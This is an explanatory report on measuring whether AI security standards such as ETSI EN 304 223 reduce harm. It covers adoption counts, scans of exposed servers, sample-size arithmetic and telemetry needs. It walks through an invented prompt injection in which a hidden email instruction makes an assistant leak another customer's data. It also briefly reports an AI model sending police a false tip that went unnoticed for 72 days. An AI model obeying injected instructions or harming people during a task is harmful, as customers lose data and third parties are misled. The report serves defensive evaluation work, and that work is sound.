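# The data needed to tell whether AI security standards reduce harm

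## What the task is and why it is hard

An AI security standard is a published set of requirements for protecting AI systems against deliberate attack. An AI system includes the model, its weights (the numbers that training produces), the data behind it, any agents that run on it (programs in which a model acts by calling other software) and the ordinary code around them. The protective measures that a standard requires are called controls, such as limiting what an agent may open on a company's network or logging every tool the agent calls. Some standards are legally binding, and others are voluntary.

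AI security standards are meant to reduce harm, such as money lost, data exposed, services interrupted and people hurt. Finding out whether a given standard does so requires data on who follows it, what attacks occur, how many succeed and how much harm they cause. Most of these data are patchy, and some are not collected at all.

### The standards and where they stand

The most finished of the main documents is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as writers of European standards. It adopted the text on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models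 and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no EU directive or regulation behind it. The standard's thirteen principles cover AI systems from design to disposal, using "shall" for what an organisation must do to conform and "should" for what ETSI recommends. In *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (2026), Woolslayer, policy counsel at HackerOne, which sells security testing, points out that the standard is not itself a legal requirement but expects it to influence audits, procurement and regulators. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a later ETSI specification, TS 104 033, for the computing platforms on which AI runs. Its requirements include secure storage of AI-related logs.

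The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two unfinished projects. One, the Cyber AI Profile, adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, which received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in November of that year the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". Only one of the preliminary draft's three focus areas concerns protecting AI systems; the others cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. An evaluator who counts everyone following the Profile will therefore include some organisations that have done nothing to protect an AI system.

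The other project will adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to AI through "overlays", each selecting and adjusting controls for one kind of use. NIST plans five: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It aimed to issue a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft overlay. The project's subject is still AI, but its title says "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence".

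Only ETSI's document, EN 304 223, is final and ready for organisations to follow, so only its effects can be studied now. Because the NIST overlays are unfinished, researchers can still collect a baseline for them, meaning measurements made before a standard takes effect. It may already be too late to do this for EN 304 223, since ETSI had published the same principles as a technical specification in April 2025 and careful firms had months to act on them before the standard came out.

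### From a published standard to less harm

A published standard reduces harm only through a series of steps, each of which has to work. For example, a firm might use an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and looks up their accounts. ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function.

1. **Standard published.** ETSI issues the provision.
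2. **Standard adopted.** The firm declares that it follows the standard, or obtains a certificate.
3. **Controls working.** The assistant really cannot open any account except the sender's, on the live system and after the latest update as well as on the day of the audit.
4. **Attacks stopped.** Somebody sends an email with a concealed instruction to forward another customer's records. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI system reads so that it obeys the attacker. The assistant has no access to those records, so the attack fails.
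5. **Harm avoided.** The records do not leak by some other route, and they would have leaked without the provision.

The hardest part is estimating what would have happened to the same organisations without the standard, because nobody can observe it. If a firm would have restricted its AI assistant anyway, any harm the restriction prevented cannot be credited to the ETSI standard.

Weakness at any link reduces the final effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of organisations adopt a standard, the control works in half of those, and a working control stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If attackers treat all organisations alike, successful attacks fall by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, or a tenth, across the exposed population (all the organisations that could suffer the attack). A fall of that size can easily be hidden by normal year-to-year variation. An evaluator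 who sees no fall cannot tell whether the standard is bad or merely unused without measuring each link separately.

Organisations can adopt a security control that runs as intended and still not reduce harm. NIST once recommended complex passwords and frequent resets. *Counting the costs*, a paper from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes how users responded by rotating through near-identical passwords and attackers learned to guess endings such as "123!", which made accounts easier to break into. Harm figures can also mislead when attackers switch targets. After the US government stepped up its operations against ransomware gangs, Microsoft's figures for 2024 appeared to show attacks on its customers nearly tripling. Perhaps they would have quadrupled otherwise, or perhaps the gangs went after softer targets and the total never changed. The council thinks the available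 data cannot settle which, and that seems right.

### The records an evaluator can use

Four main sources of data bear on the chain, each at a different place.

Telemetry is the record a system automatically produces of its own activity, such as a log of the prompts an assistant received and the tools it called. It is the best evidence on whether controls work, and it can also reveal blocked attacks, though only inside the organisation that keeps the log.

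Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure, which agencies and security firms often distribute as feeds. An evaluator can use it to learn which attacks are in use, and therefore what the controls had to stop, but can seldom use it to learn whether a particular control stopped them.

Vulnerability databases list known weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The main public system for software, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each one an identifier. These databases provide only indirect evidence of whether controls work, because an entry describes a flaw in a product and does not record which organisations still have it.

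Incident reports describe events in which an AI system was successfully attacked or caused harm, though reporting regimes define "incident" differently. They cover successful attacks and sometimes the beginning of the harm.

None of these four contains a reliable list of adopters, so the list has to be compiled from certificates, declarations and surveys. Data on the cost of incidents comes mostly from insurance claims and other surveys.

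Evaluators also see only some of the incidents that happen. The detection rate is the share of real incidents that somebody notices. The reporting rate is the share that reaches a given database, and it cannot exceed the detection rate. A standard can change both rates, so raw counts can mislead. ETSI requires organisations that run AI systems to log what the system and its users do, and better logs help victims notice more incidents. Suppose 100 attacks succeed in a year and 10 of them reach a database. After the standard takes effect, successful attacks drop to 80 a year, but the new logs raise the share that reaches the database to a quarter. The recorded count doubles from 10 to 20 even though successful attacks have fallen by a fifth.

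### Inputs, attributes and outcomes

The Atlantic Council's way of sorting measurements guards against this kind of mistake. It treats all of cybersecurity as one complex system. Inputs are forces largely external to the system, chiefly market incentives and policy choices. Attributes describe the system itself, such as adoption rates and the severity of known flaws. Outcomes are the benefits of digital technology and the harms from its failures. Under this scheme, a published standard is an input and its adoption rate is an attribute, so neither shows whether there is less harm.

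Vulnerability counts are the council's clearest example of an attribute. A single cloud provider can use them as a list of things to fix. For a policymaker, they are "some vague blend of deficiency in technology design and success in vulnerability detection", since they rise both when software gets worse and when people look harder. Even a falling count may be weak evidence of progress. Use-after-free bugs, where a program keeps using memory it has already released, fell from about 50 percent of the memory-safety flaws Microsoft patched in 2015 to 15 percent in 2022, but almost all other kinds of memory flaw increased over the same years. The figures also cover only discovered flaws, and don't show which ones attackers used or what damage followed.

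The council classifies even the frequency of incidents as an attribute rather than an outcome. That is probably too strict for judging a security standard, whose immediate purpose is to stop attacks from succeeding. Successful attacks, unlike passed audits, are events in the world, so it is reasonable to call them outcomes too, though counting them does not measure harm.

The lack of outcome data is already a problem for US policy. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy and its implementation plan. The plan had 69 initiatives. CyberScoop, a trade news site, reported that these had milestones and completion dates but no measure of whether they achieved anything. GAO asked for outcome measures. Staff of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White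 House office in charge of the strategy, replied that developing them was not yet realistic because such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". Congress created ONCD in 2021, and its duties include monitoring and assessing how effectively agencies carry out national cyber policy.

GAO did not accept the reply. It pointed out that the Treasury already collected data on the number and dollar value of ransomware-related incidents, about $886 million for 2021, so measurement was feasible. ONCD agreed to the recommendation. In August 2025, GAO still listed it as open, and ONCD officials expected to meet it in full with the 2026 update of the plan.

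Each side was partly right. A figure for losses existed, as GAO said, but the $886 million is a total for reported incidents and does not measure what the strategy achieved. It could change because of more attacks, costlier ones or better reporting. The Atlantic Council adds that two other measures GAO had suggested, tallies of incident reports by sector and the frequency of government operations against attackers, are also attributes. General cybersecurity was in this position in 2024 after decades of practice, and AI security is at an earlier stage.

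### What AI adds to the difficulty

With ordinary software, a tester can often establish whether a given attack works. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Suppose an injected instruction succeeds on 2 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it five times has about a 90 percent chance (0.98⁵) of seeing it fail every time, and may well record the control as working. An attacker who tries it 100 times has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A claim that a control works therefore needs to include the attack's measured success rate and the number of attempts. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

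Attacks written in plain language are also hard to track. Much of the sharing of threat information relies on things a computer can match exactly, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server. An attacker can reword a plain-language attack, translate it or bury it in an email, and the new version will match nothing on a list. To recognise the attack later, a firm has to keep the text itself, which may be full of customers' private information that the firm would rather not store, let alone share.

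AI systems also change during the evaluation. Woolslayer lists model updates, evolving guardrails and new integrations among the things that shift after launch. HackerOne has an interest in frequent testing, but ETSI similarly says developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. If a standard takes effect in March and the model's provider replaces the model in June, a fall in successful attacks by December could be due to either. A shorter window would not solve this, because incidents are partly a matter of luck and a few months of data from a few firms can easily mislead. Evaluators need years of data, and the systems change substantially in that time. Participants in NIST's January 2026 workshop on the Cyber AI Profile raised a similar concern about how stable the Profile itself would be over time.

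Finally, no single organisation holds all the evidence about an attack. ETSI distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who deploy it in their own infrastructure. One company can be both, but a bank that rents a model from an AI laboratory is only the operator. The standard requires operators to log system and user actions, and developers to keep an audit trail of the system's models, datasets and prompts. The laboratory may know exactly which version of the model ran and whether its own filters caught anything, while the bank knows that its assistant then sent a payment. Both sets of records are needed to establish that an attack succeeded and why. Yet ETSI only recommends that developers pass their documentation and test findings to operators, and none of the standard's thirteen principles obliges either party to show its logs to an outside evaluator.

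People in the field consider closing this gap a high priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked sharing incident and threat information second in importance among the priorities they considered, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI. Some of the paper's contributors work for firms that sell AI security services, and they disclose that several recommendations could benefit those firms, but information sharing is not among those they name.

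## Define the question and count who is exposed

To measure whether a standard reduces harm, an evaluator must first specify which harm, in which organisations, over what period and compared with what. For ETSI's EN 304 223, a workable question is how much following the standard changed the yearly chance that an organisation whose AI agents handle customer data would lose records or money to an attack on an agent. The answer is the difference between adopters' risk with the standard and their risk without it. The evaluator can, at least in principle, count the adopters that suffered such an incident, but has to estimate how many would have suffered one without the standard, known as the counterfactual, from other organisations or from earlier years.

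This report uses an invented example from here on. Suppose 4,000 organisations run AI agents on customer data and 2,000 of them adopt a standard. The yearly chance of a harmful incident is 2 percent without the standard and 1 percent with it, so in an average year 40 non-adopters and 20 adopters suffer an incident. The two groups are alike in everything except adoption, so the standard halves the risk and prevents 20 incidents a year. A real evaluator would not know these numbers in advance.

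Each organisation should count once however many incidents it suffers, or a single firm that attackers hit thirty times would outweigh all the others. The count has to stay open for some months after the year ends, because a theft in November may not be discovered until March. A government deciding whether to make a standard compulsory needs to know more than a firm deciding whether to adopt it, because if attackers who fail against adopters move on to other organisations, the standard shifted some of the 40 incidents onto them.

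Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for five basic kinds of security control, including firewalls and prompt software updates. At the scheme's ten-year mark, a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), an independent evaluation that the government published the same day, estimated that about 31 percent of large private businesses had a certificate, compared with 0.2 percent of those with fewer than ten staff. Certified and uncertified organisations therefore differ greatly in size. Large firms probably attract more attacks but also employ more people to stop them, so it is hard to guess even the direction of the bias. Unless the insurers compared similar firms, the 92 percent figure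 reflects both the effect of the scheme and the kind of firm that joins it.

Pye Tait Consulting considered three ways to estimate what would have happened without certification. It could compare certified organisations with others that had never held a certificate, measure organisations before certification and again at least 12 months later, or construct an estimate from general statistics. It chose the comparison group because that was quick and the scheme had already run for nine years. It decided not to measure the scheme's effect on successful attacks, because some organisations may never have suffered one and others may not want to admit it.

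The remaining evidence was mostly opinion. Of 606 current and former certificate holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Holders rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Pye Tait Consulting thinks this shows that the scheme's users are more aware of the risks, but worried organisations may be more likely to apply. The holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme, in which case it prevented very little.

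### Four things that people call adoption

An organisation said to have adopted a standard may hold a certificate, have installed the controls, have controls that work, or have controls that work against the attacks criminals are using now. Each of these needs to be measured separately.

Certificates are the easiest to count, but people can still miscount them. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations obtained Cyber Essentials, and 9,905 of them also obtained the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, for a total of 41,199 certificates. For the year to June 2026 the official total was 61,430, but CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) puts the number of basic certificates at 46,245. Every Plus holder must first have a basic certificate, so treating the total as a count of organisations overstates adoption by about a third. Certificates also lapse after 12 months, according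 to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials management information*, so a running total since the scheme began would overstate current adoption even more.

Evaluators mostly find out whether organisations have installed controls by asking them. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 47 percent of businesses used two-factor authentication and 30 percent monitored their users. The accuracy of such answers depends on what the respondent knows. Questions about AI are also vaguer. Business Chief's *Cyber Breaches Survey*, an article on the same survey, quotes a commentator on the "three in four businesses exploring AI" that have no security framework around it. "Exploring" could mean anything from a pilot to a live agent, and an organisation can have a framework without having installed any controls. A basic Cyber Essentials certificate is somewhat better evidence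 because an assessor reviews the organisation's answers, but those answers are still self-reported.

Testing is needed to show whether a control works. The email assistant described earlier should be able to open only the sender's account, so someone has to ask the live system for another customer's account, confirm that the request fails, and repeat the test after every update. Cyber Essentials Plus includes independent testing of a sample of an organisation's systems, which shows whether the controls worked on those systems on that day. Logs can provide evidence for the days between tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report on workshops and 87 papers, distinguishes compliance monitoring (does the system follow the rules?) from security monitoring (is it secure against attack and misuse?). It also describes validated methods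 for monitoring AI systems after release as only beginning to appear, so an evaluator will find no accepted test to use.

A control can pass an old test and still fail against current attacks. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation in which the Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99 percent of the vulnerabilities that an attacker could reach from the internet. That is strong evidence about the vulnerabilities of 2015 but little evidence about attacks such as an instruction hidden in an email to an AI assistant. Evaluators have to update their test attacks to match what attackers are doing, and report when they last did so with the result.

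Outside observers can check a few controls without asking anyone, but the totals they get can mislead. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach an Ollama server can usually use it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, probed the public IPv4 address space for such servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded which version each one ran. After the developers fixed one flaw, the share of servers on older versions fell from 55 to 24 percent in seven months. Little of that fall came from patching. Across the five flaws that the researchers followed, at most 2.9 percent of the addresses running an unfixed version at the start had upgraded by the end, while between 30 and 65 percent had disappeared and new servers had arrived with newer software.

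Addresses don't match machines exactly. A cloud server can return under a new address after an upgrade, so the true patching rate may be higher. Even so, if a standard requiring prompt updates had taken effect during those seven months, the fall would have made it look very successful. To measure adoption, an evaluator has to follow the same organisations over time rather than compare two totals.

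### Counting who could suffer the incident

A risk of 1 or 2 percent is a share of the exposed population, which here means all organisations whose agents handle customer data. Counting the wrong population can reverse the result. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example takes the 2,000 non-adopters from a general business register, and only a fifth of them run such agents. Those 400 organisations will have about 8 incidents a year. The adopters, who all run such agents, will have 20, so the standard will appear to have more than doubled the risk.

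The most direct source is an organisation's own inventory of its AI systems. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that a NIST workshop on incident management stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents, identities and third-party dependencies. Such records could show an evaluator that a firm has, say, three agents, two of which can read customer files. An inventory misses whatever nobody registered, such as an AI feature that a supplier switched on in existing software. Firms also keep inventories for their own use, so the evaluator needs permission to see them. Firms with tidy inventories are also likely to be better run than the rest.

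A bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a piece of software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, has published a voluntary minimum set of contents for AI systems' bills. It covers models, datasets and infrastructure, and has fields for the security controls in place and any security standards or certifications the producer has obtained. An evaluator could use these bills to find which products claim to follow a standard. The model's version, date and hash (a fingerprint computed from the file) would also show when a provider had replaced the model. But if whoever writes the bill can't access the model file, as will often happen with a rented model, the working group tells them to enter "unknown" for the hash.

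However, bills of materials describe products, and a product may run in one organisation or in ten thousand. The operator may also have switched off a control that the producer listed. The working group considered including a field for how much a system can decide on its own but left it out, partly because countries may handle the matter differently. An evaluator may therefore struggle to identify agents from the bills alone.

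Without anyone's cooperation, scanners can count one kind of system, model servers that answer requests from the open internet. Researchers call these servers "exposed", a much narrower use of the word than in "exposed population". Published counts of them differ enormously. Xu and colleagues probed addresses directly. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps the internet. For *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack queried Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and compared the result with an earlier search by the security group Cisco Talos. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) repeats an estimate by the security firm Cyera. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered several model-serving programs besides Ollama.

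| Source | Date | What the count covers | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | 2025 | Servers running any of several programs | 320,012 |
| Cisco Talos, cited by insecurestack | September 2025 | Ollama servers listed in Shodan | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Ollama servers seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | Ollama addresses seen at least once | 152,137 |
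| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | Ollama addresses seen that day | 16,059 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers listed in Shodan | about 25,000 |
| Cyera, cited by NewMaxx | May 2026 | Ollama servers, estimated | about 300,000 |

Much of the spread comes from how long each count ran. Half of the addresses that Xu and colleagues found appeared on five days or fewer, and 26 percent on a single day, so their total for the year is more than nine times their total for the last day. The counting method also affects the result. Going by the two Shodan searches, the number of Ollama servers rose 22-fold in seven months. But Xu and colleagues' daily count stayed above 10,000 throughout their year, which includes September 2025, so most of that rise must come from what Shodan listed and how the searchers queried it. Xu and colleagues' scan also missed servers, because it covered only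 the port (the numbered channel) that Ollama uses by default. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, which checked every port, found more than a quarter of its 10,600 servers on other ports.

None of these figures is a count of organisations. SentinelLABS could not assign a network type, let alone an owner, to as many as 19 percent of the servers it found, and many may belong to hobbyists. Scans also have a bias that a better scanner would not remove. An organisation that follows a standard and closes its server to the public disappears from the scan, so the servers that remain belong disproportionately to organisations that did not. Scans are useful for checking whether a particular control is missing, but they provide a poor denominator for calculating risk.

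Agents are harder to scan for than model servers. Many reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a format Anthropic released in 2024, in which an "MCP server" provides each set of tools. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, notes that Censys could see more than 21,000 of these servers on the public internet in May 2026. He drew candidates from eleven sources, including code repositories and three scanning services, and found that none covered the population adequately on its own. He confirmed 640 live servers that July. Scans miss MCP servers that run on a user's own machine. Padilla also found that 91.8 percent of the 414 servers he tested lacked OAuth, a common access control, but that figure describes only servers open enough for a stranger to test.

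Surveys of business AI use come closest to counting the organisations exposed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of US businesses using AI was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on a supplement to the same survey, reports 18 percent, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. If harm grows with firm size, the weighted figure is the better guide to potential harm. Neither figure shows how many firms have agents that handle customer data, so an evaluator would have to add a survey question about that.

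Surveys of firms also miss staff who use tools their employer has not approved. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the firms' 18 percent with a survey of individuals, in which about 41 percent reported using generative AI for work. Large firms' greater use of AI could explain most of the gap. But if AI users worked only at firms that report using AI, their share could hardly exceed the weighted 32 percent. If both surveys are taken at face value, about 9 people in 100 use generative AI for work at employers that report no use. This figure is rough because the surveys cover different people and word their questions differently. Still, a firm is exposed if an employee pastes customer records into a private account, even if the firm's survey answer or inventory shows no AI use.

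For most evaluations, the practical choice is to recruit a fixed panel of adopters and non-adopters, get an inventory of AI systems from each, and confidentially ask a sample of their staff which AI tools they use. National surveys can then show whether the organizations in the panel resemble the wider population in size and sector.

### Why the baseline cannot wait

If an evaluator knows only that adopters had 20 incidents and non-adopters had 40, the counts could have been the same the year before adoption. That would suggest that the adopters were already more careful firms and that the standard had no effect. To check, the evaluator needs baseline counts for both groups that use the same definition of an incident.

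Nobody can reconstruct most of that later. If an agent kept no log in 2025, there will be no 2025 log to examine in 2027, and people can't recall an incident that nobody noticed. The systems themselves also disappear quickly. Of the 464 MCP servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of testing, 41.6 percent were gone by the next round three days later. People's memories of earlier years are also unreliable, particularly after they have learned from an audit what they should have been doing.

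Even a continuous survey can stop being comparable over time if its questions change. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which covers far more uses (Federal Reserve, 2026). ETSI adopted EN 304 223 the following month, so anyone comparing the exposed population in the United States before and after the standard's adoption would have to separate real growth from the effect of the new wording.

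A baseline should cover at least a full year and start before the final text of a standard appears, because firms act on drafts. It should also record how each organisation detects incidents, since the standard's logging requirements may change that.

### How many organisations the study needs

In the invented example, 40 incidents against 20 looks decisive. But chance alone would typically move the 40 up or down by about six in a given year and the 20 by four or five. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of organisations needed in each group, *n*, to tell a real difference from luck:

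n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly risk without the standard and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 limits false alarms: if the standard had no effect, the study would wrongly report one, in either direction, 5 percent of the time (a 5 percent two-sided test). The 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. With risks of 2 and 1 percent,

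n = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300.

The example has 2,000 organisations in each group, which is slightly too few. Its chance of detecting the difference is about 74 percent, and that is if the evaluator learns of every incident. Suppose only a quarter of incidents come to light in each group. The visible risks are then 0.5 and 0.25 percent, and

n = 7.84 × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.0025 × 0.9975) ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 9,400.

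The evaluator would need 9,400 organisations in each group, more than twice as many as the whole example contains. If the standard really halves the risk, an evaluator with 2,000 in each group would expect to record 10 incidents without the standard and 5 with it, and would have only about a 25 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Pooling data across years would help, but reaching 9,400 would take almost five years, and the agents, the attacks and probably the standard would all change in that time.

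A study also needs more organisations if it treats certificates as proof of working controls. If the controls worked at only half of the adopters, cutting risk there from 2 to 1 percent, the adopters' average risk would be 1.5 percent. Detecting the difference between 2 and 1.5 percent takes about 10,800 organisations in each group, even if every incident is known.

An evaluator with a small panel can instead count a more common event, such as a successful prompt injection, whether or not it caused a loss. If 20 percent of non-adopters and 10 percent of adopters suffered one in a year, about 200 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The evaluator would then have to show separately that fewer successful attacks mean less harm.

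The formula accounts only for chance. It assumes that the two groups started with the same risk and notice the same share of their incidents. If adopters noticed half of their 20 incidents because they had better logs, while non-adopters still noticed a quarter of their 40, the evaluator would record 10 in each group. Adding more organisations would not correct the error.

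## Collect telemetry from AI systems

Telemetry is the first step in correcting for differences in the share of incidents that adopters and non-adopters notice. Before the baseline year, the evaluator has to agree with each organisation in the panel what its AI systems will record, how long it will keep the records and who may see them.

### What to record

Ordinary security monitoring relies on network logs of connections between machines, device logs of the programs that ran, and identity logs of what each account signed in to and opened. These remain useful for AI systems, but they omit the text a model reads, which contains the attack in a prompt injection. RockCyber, a consultancy, points out that such an attack never appears in a firewall log. According to its summary, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, advises also capturing prompts, the model's processing of them,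 the tools it ran and changes to its memory. An evaluator also needs the documents the system retrieved, the permissions in force, the exact model version and, where possible, the model's stated reasoning, the text many models generate before they answer.

The email assistant described earlier shows what each record contributes. Suppose a software update accidentally removes the limit that kept the assistant to the sender's own account. Customer A, an attacker, sends an email asking about a refund and hides an instruction in it to look up customer B and include B's address and balance in the reply. The assistant follows the instruction.

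| Record | What it contains afterwards | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Network log | One email in, one email out, an encrypted connection to the model's provider | Nothing unusual |
| Device log | The assistant's program running as on any other day | Nothing unusual |
| Identity log | The assistant's account opened B's record at 10:14 | Little alone, since the assistant opens hundreds of records a day |
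| Prompt | The full email with the hidden instruction | That this was an attack |
| Retrieved documents | Any attachment or help page, in the version the assistant read | Whether another instruction came from there |
| Tool calls and permissions | A lookup of B while answering A, which the permissions allowed | That the control failed |
| Model and software version | The update installed the day before | Roughly when the control failed |
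| Output | The reply with B's address and balance | What leaked, and to whom |
| Stated reasoning | Perhaps a sentence about why the assistant looked up B | Perhaps why it obeyed |

The simplest way to find this attack is to compare the account of the person who wrote in with the account the assistant opened, which requires no email text. But a mismatch could also mean that the assistant confused two customers on its own, which isn't a security failure in the sense used here. Investigators need the prompt to tell the two cases apart.

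If the limit had still been in place, the tool log would contain a refused lookup. Refusals are direct evidence that a control stopped a real attempt, and a firm that logs only successful calls loses that evidence.

Another advantage of identity logs is that the system an agent accesses writes them, so the evidence does not come from the agent itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a voluntary guide that NIST, NSA and CISA (2026) published in October, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, reports that the guide names four layers to monitor: the model, the harness (the software that runs the agent), the host machine and the network. The piece criticises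 the guide for leaving out identity, the layer of accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga may gain from more attention to logs, but the criticism is a good one.

The guide's definition of an "SI control incident" could also mislead an evaluator. It covers only significant actions that nobody instructed, and NIST, NSA and CISA treat an attacker's hidden command as an instruction. A firm that built its records around this definition would leave out prompt injections.

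### The reasoning layer

On 2 November 2026 NIST announced *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its report on a May workshop about AI incidents that drew more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. According to ExecutiveGov, one technical priority from the workshop was "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of activity inside an AI system that conventional monitoring may miss, such as prompt injection, changes in the model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. The phrase appears to cover prompts and the choice of tools as well as the model's stated reasoning. In a talk listed in the workshop programme (NIST, 2026), Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an AI security company, argued that the usual stages of incident response still apply to agents but that each has a weak point, which for detection is that the signals move into the reasoning layer.

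Workshop participants also heard that a missing log is a bigger problem for AI systems than for ordinary software. Investigators can often rerun ordinary software to see what happened, but an AI system may produce a different output under similar conditions, so the original record may be the only evidence.

Stated reasoning needs more caution than the other records. A model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output, so it is not a direct record of how the model reached its answer. In their NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues cite work in which monitoring a model by reading its reasoning showed early promise but needed more research. Developers may also restrict access to stated reasoning for commercial reasons, so some organisations will have it and others will not. An evaluator can use it to explain an incident, but the count of incidents should not depend on it.

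### Formats and retention

Logs from different organisations can be pooled only if each field means the same thing in all of them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring tools build on, publishes naming conventions for generative AI. These cover the model that the software requested, the model that answered, the amount of text processed and each tool called. Having separate fields for the two models is useful when a provider replaces a model without changing its name. A shared identifier links the steps of a task, so an investigator can go from an email to the lookup that followed and on to the reply.

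The conventions make recording the text of prompts and outputs optional, because the text can be sensitive and take up a lot of storage. Two firms can therefore both follow the conventions while only one can confirm a prompt injection. An evaluator has to specify which fields firms must record, as well as the format, and note which version of the conventions each firm uses, because the project has changed field names.

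NIST's general guide to managing logs, SP 800-92, dates from 2006 and predates AI agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI. NIST could then update SP 800-92 or publish supplementary guidance, covering model life cycle events, telemetry, the origin of data and models, and evidence for investigations. The road map sets no deadlines, so anyone who starts collecting a baseline now has to write their own specification.

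The specification should say how long to keep the records. The TechRadar piece lists some delays from 2026. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. These delays measure different things (detection, notification and confirmation), but in all three cases, a firm that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left from the incident to check.

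Firms need to keep records even longer for a study. If the study counts incidents from January to December and adds late reports until the end of the following June, the January logs have to last 18 months. Firms could keep the text of prompts for less time than other records if they save a copy whenever an alert or complaint comes in.

### Who holds the records

A firm that rents an AI system from a vendor holds only part of the evidence. With a hosted agent, according to TechRadar, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps, while the customer keeps the audit logs of its own accounts, cloud services and databases. ExecutiveGov adds that resellers, cloud companies and managed service providers may also control technical records. Workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence.

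An evaluator should get the same commitments before the study starts. After an incident, the holder of the logs may be facing a lawsuit, which gives it a strong reason to refuse to share them. Even a willing firm may be unable to share its activity logs, because they may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, and some firms have promised their business customers not to share that data. Employers have no prompt logs when staff use AI tools on private accounts.

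### What NIST learned about monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, broadly surveys what makes deployed AI systems hard to monitor. The team drafted its categories from 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025 with specialists from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It expanded the set to 87 papers by following citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by type of monitoring and type of problem, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

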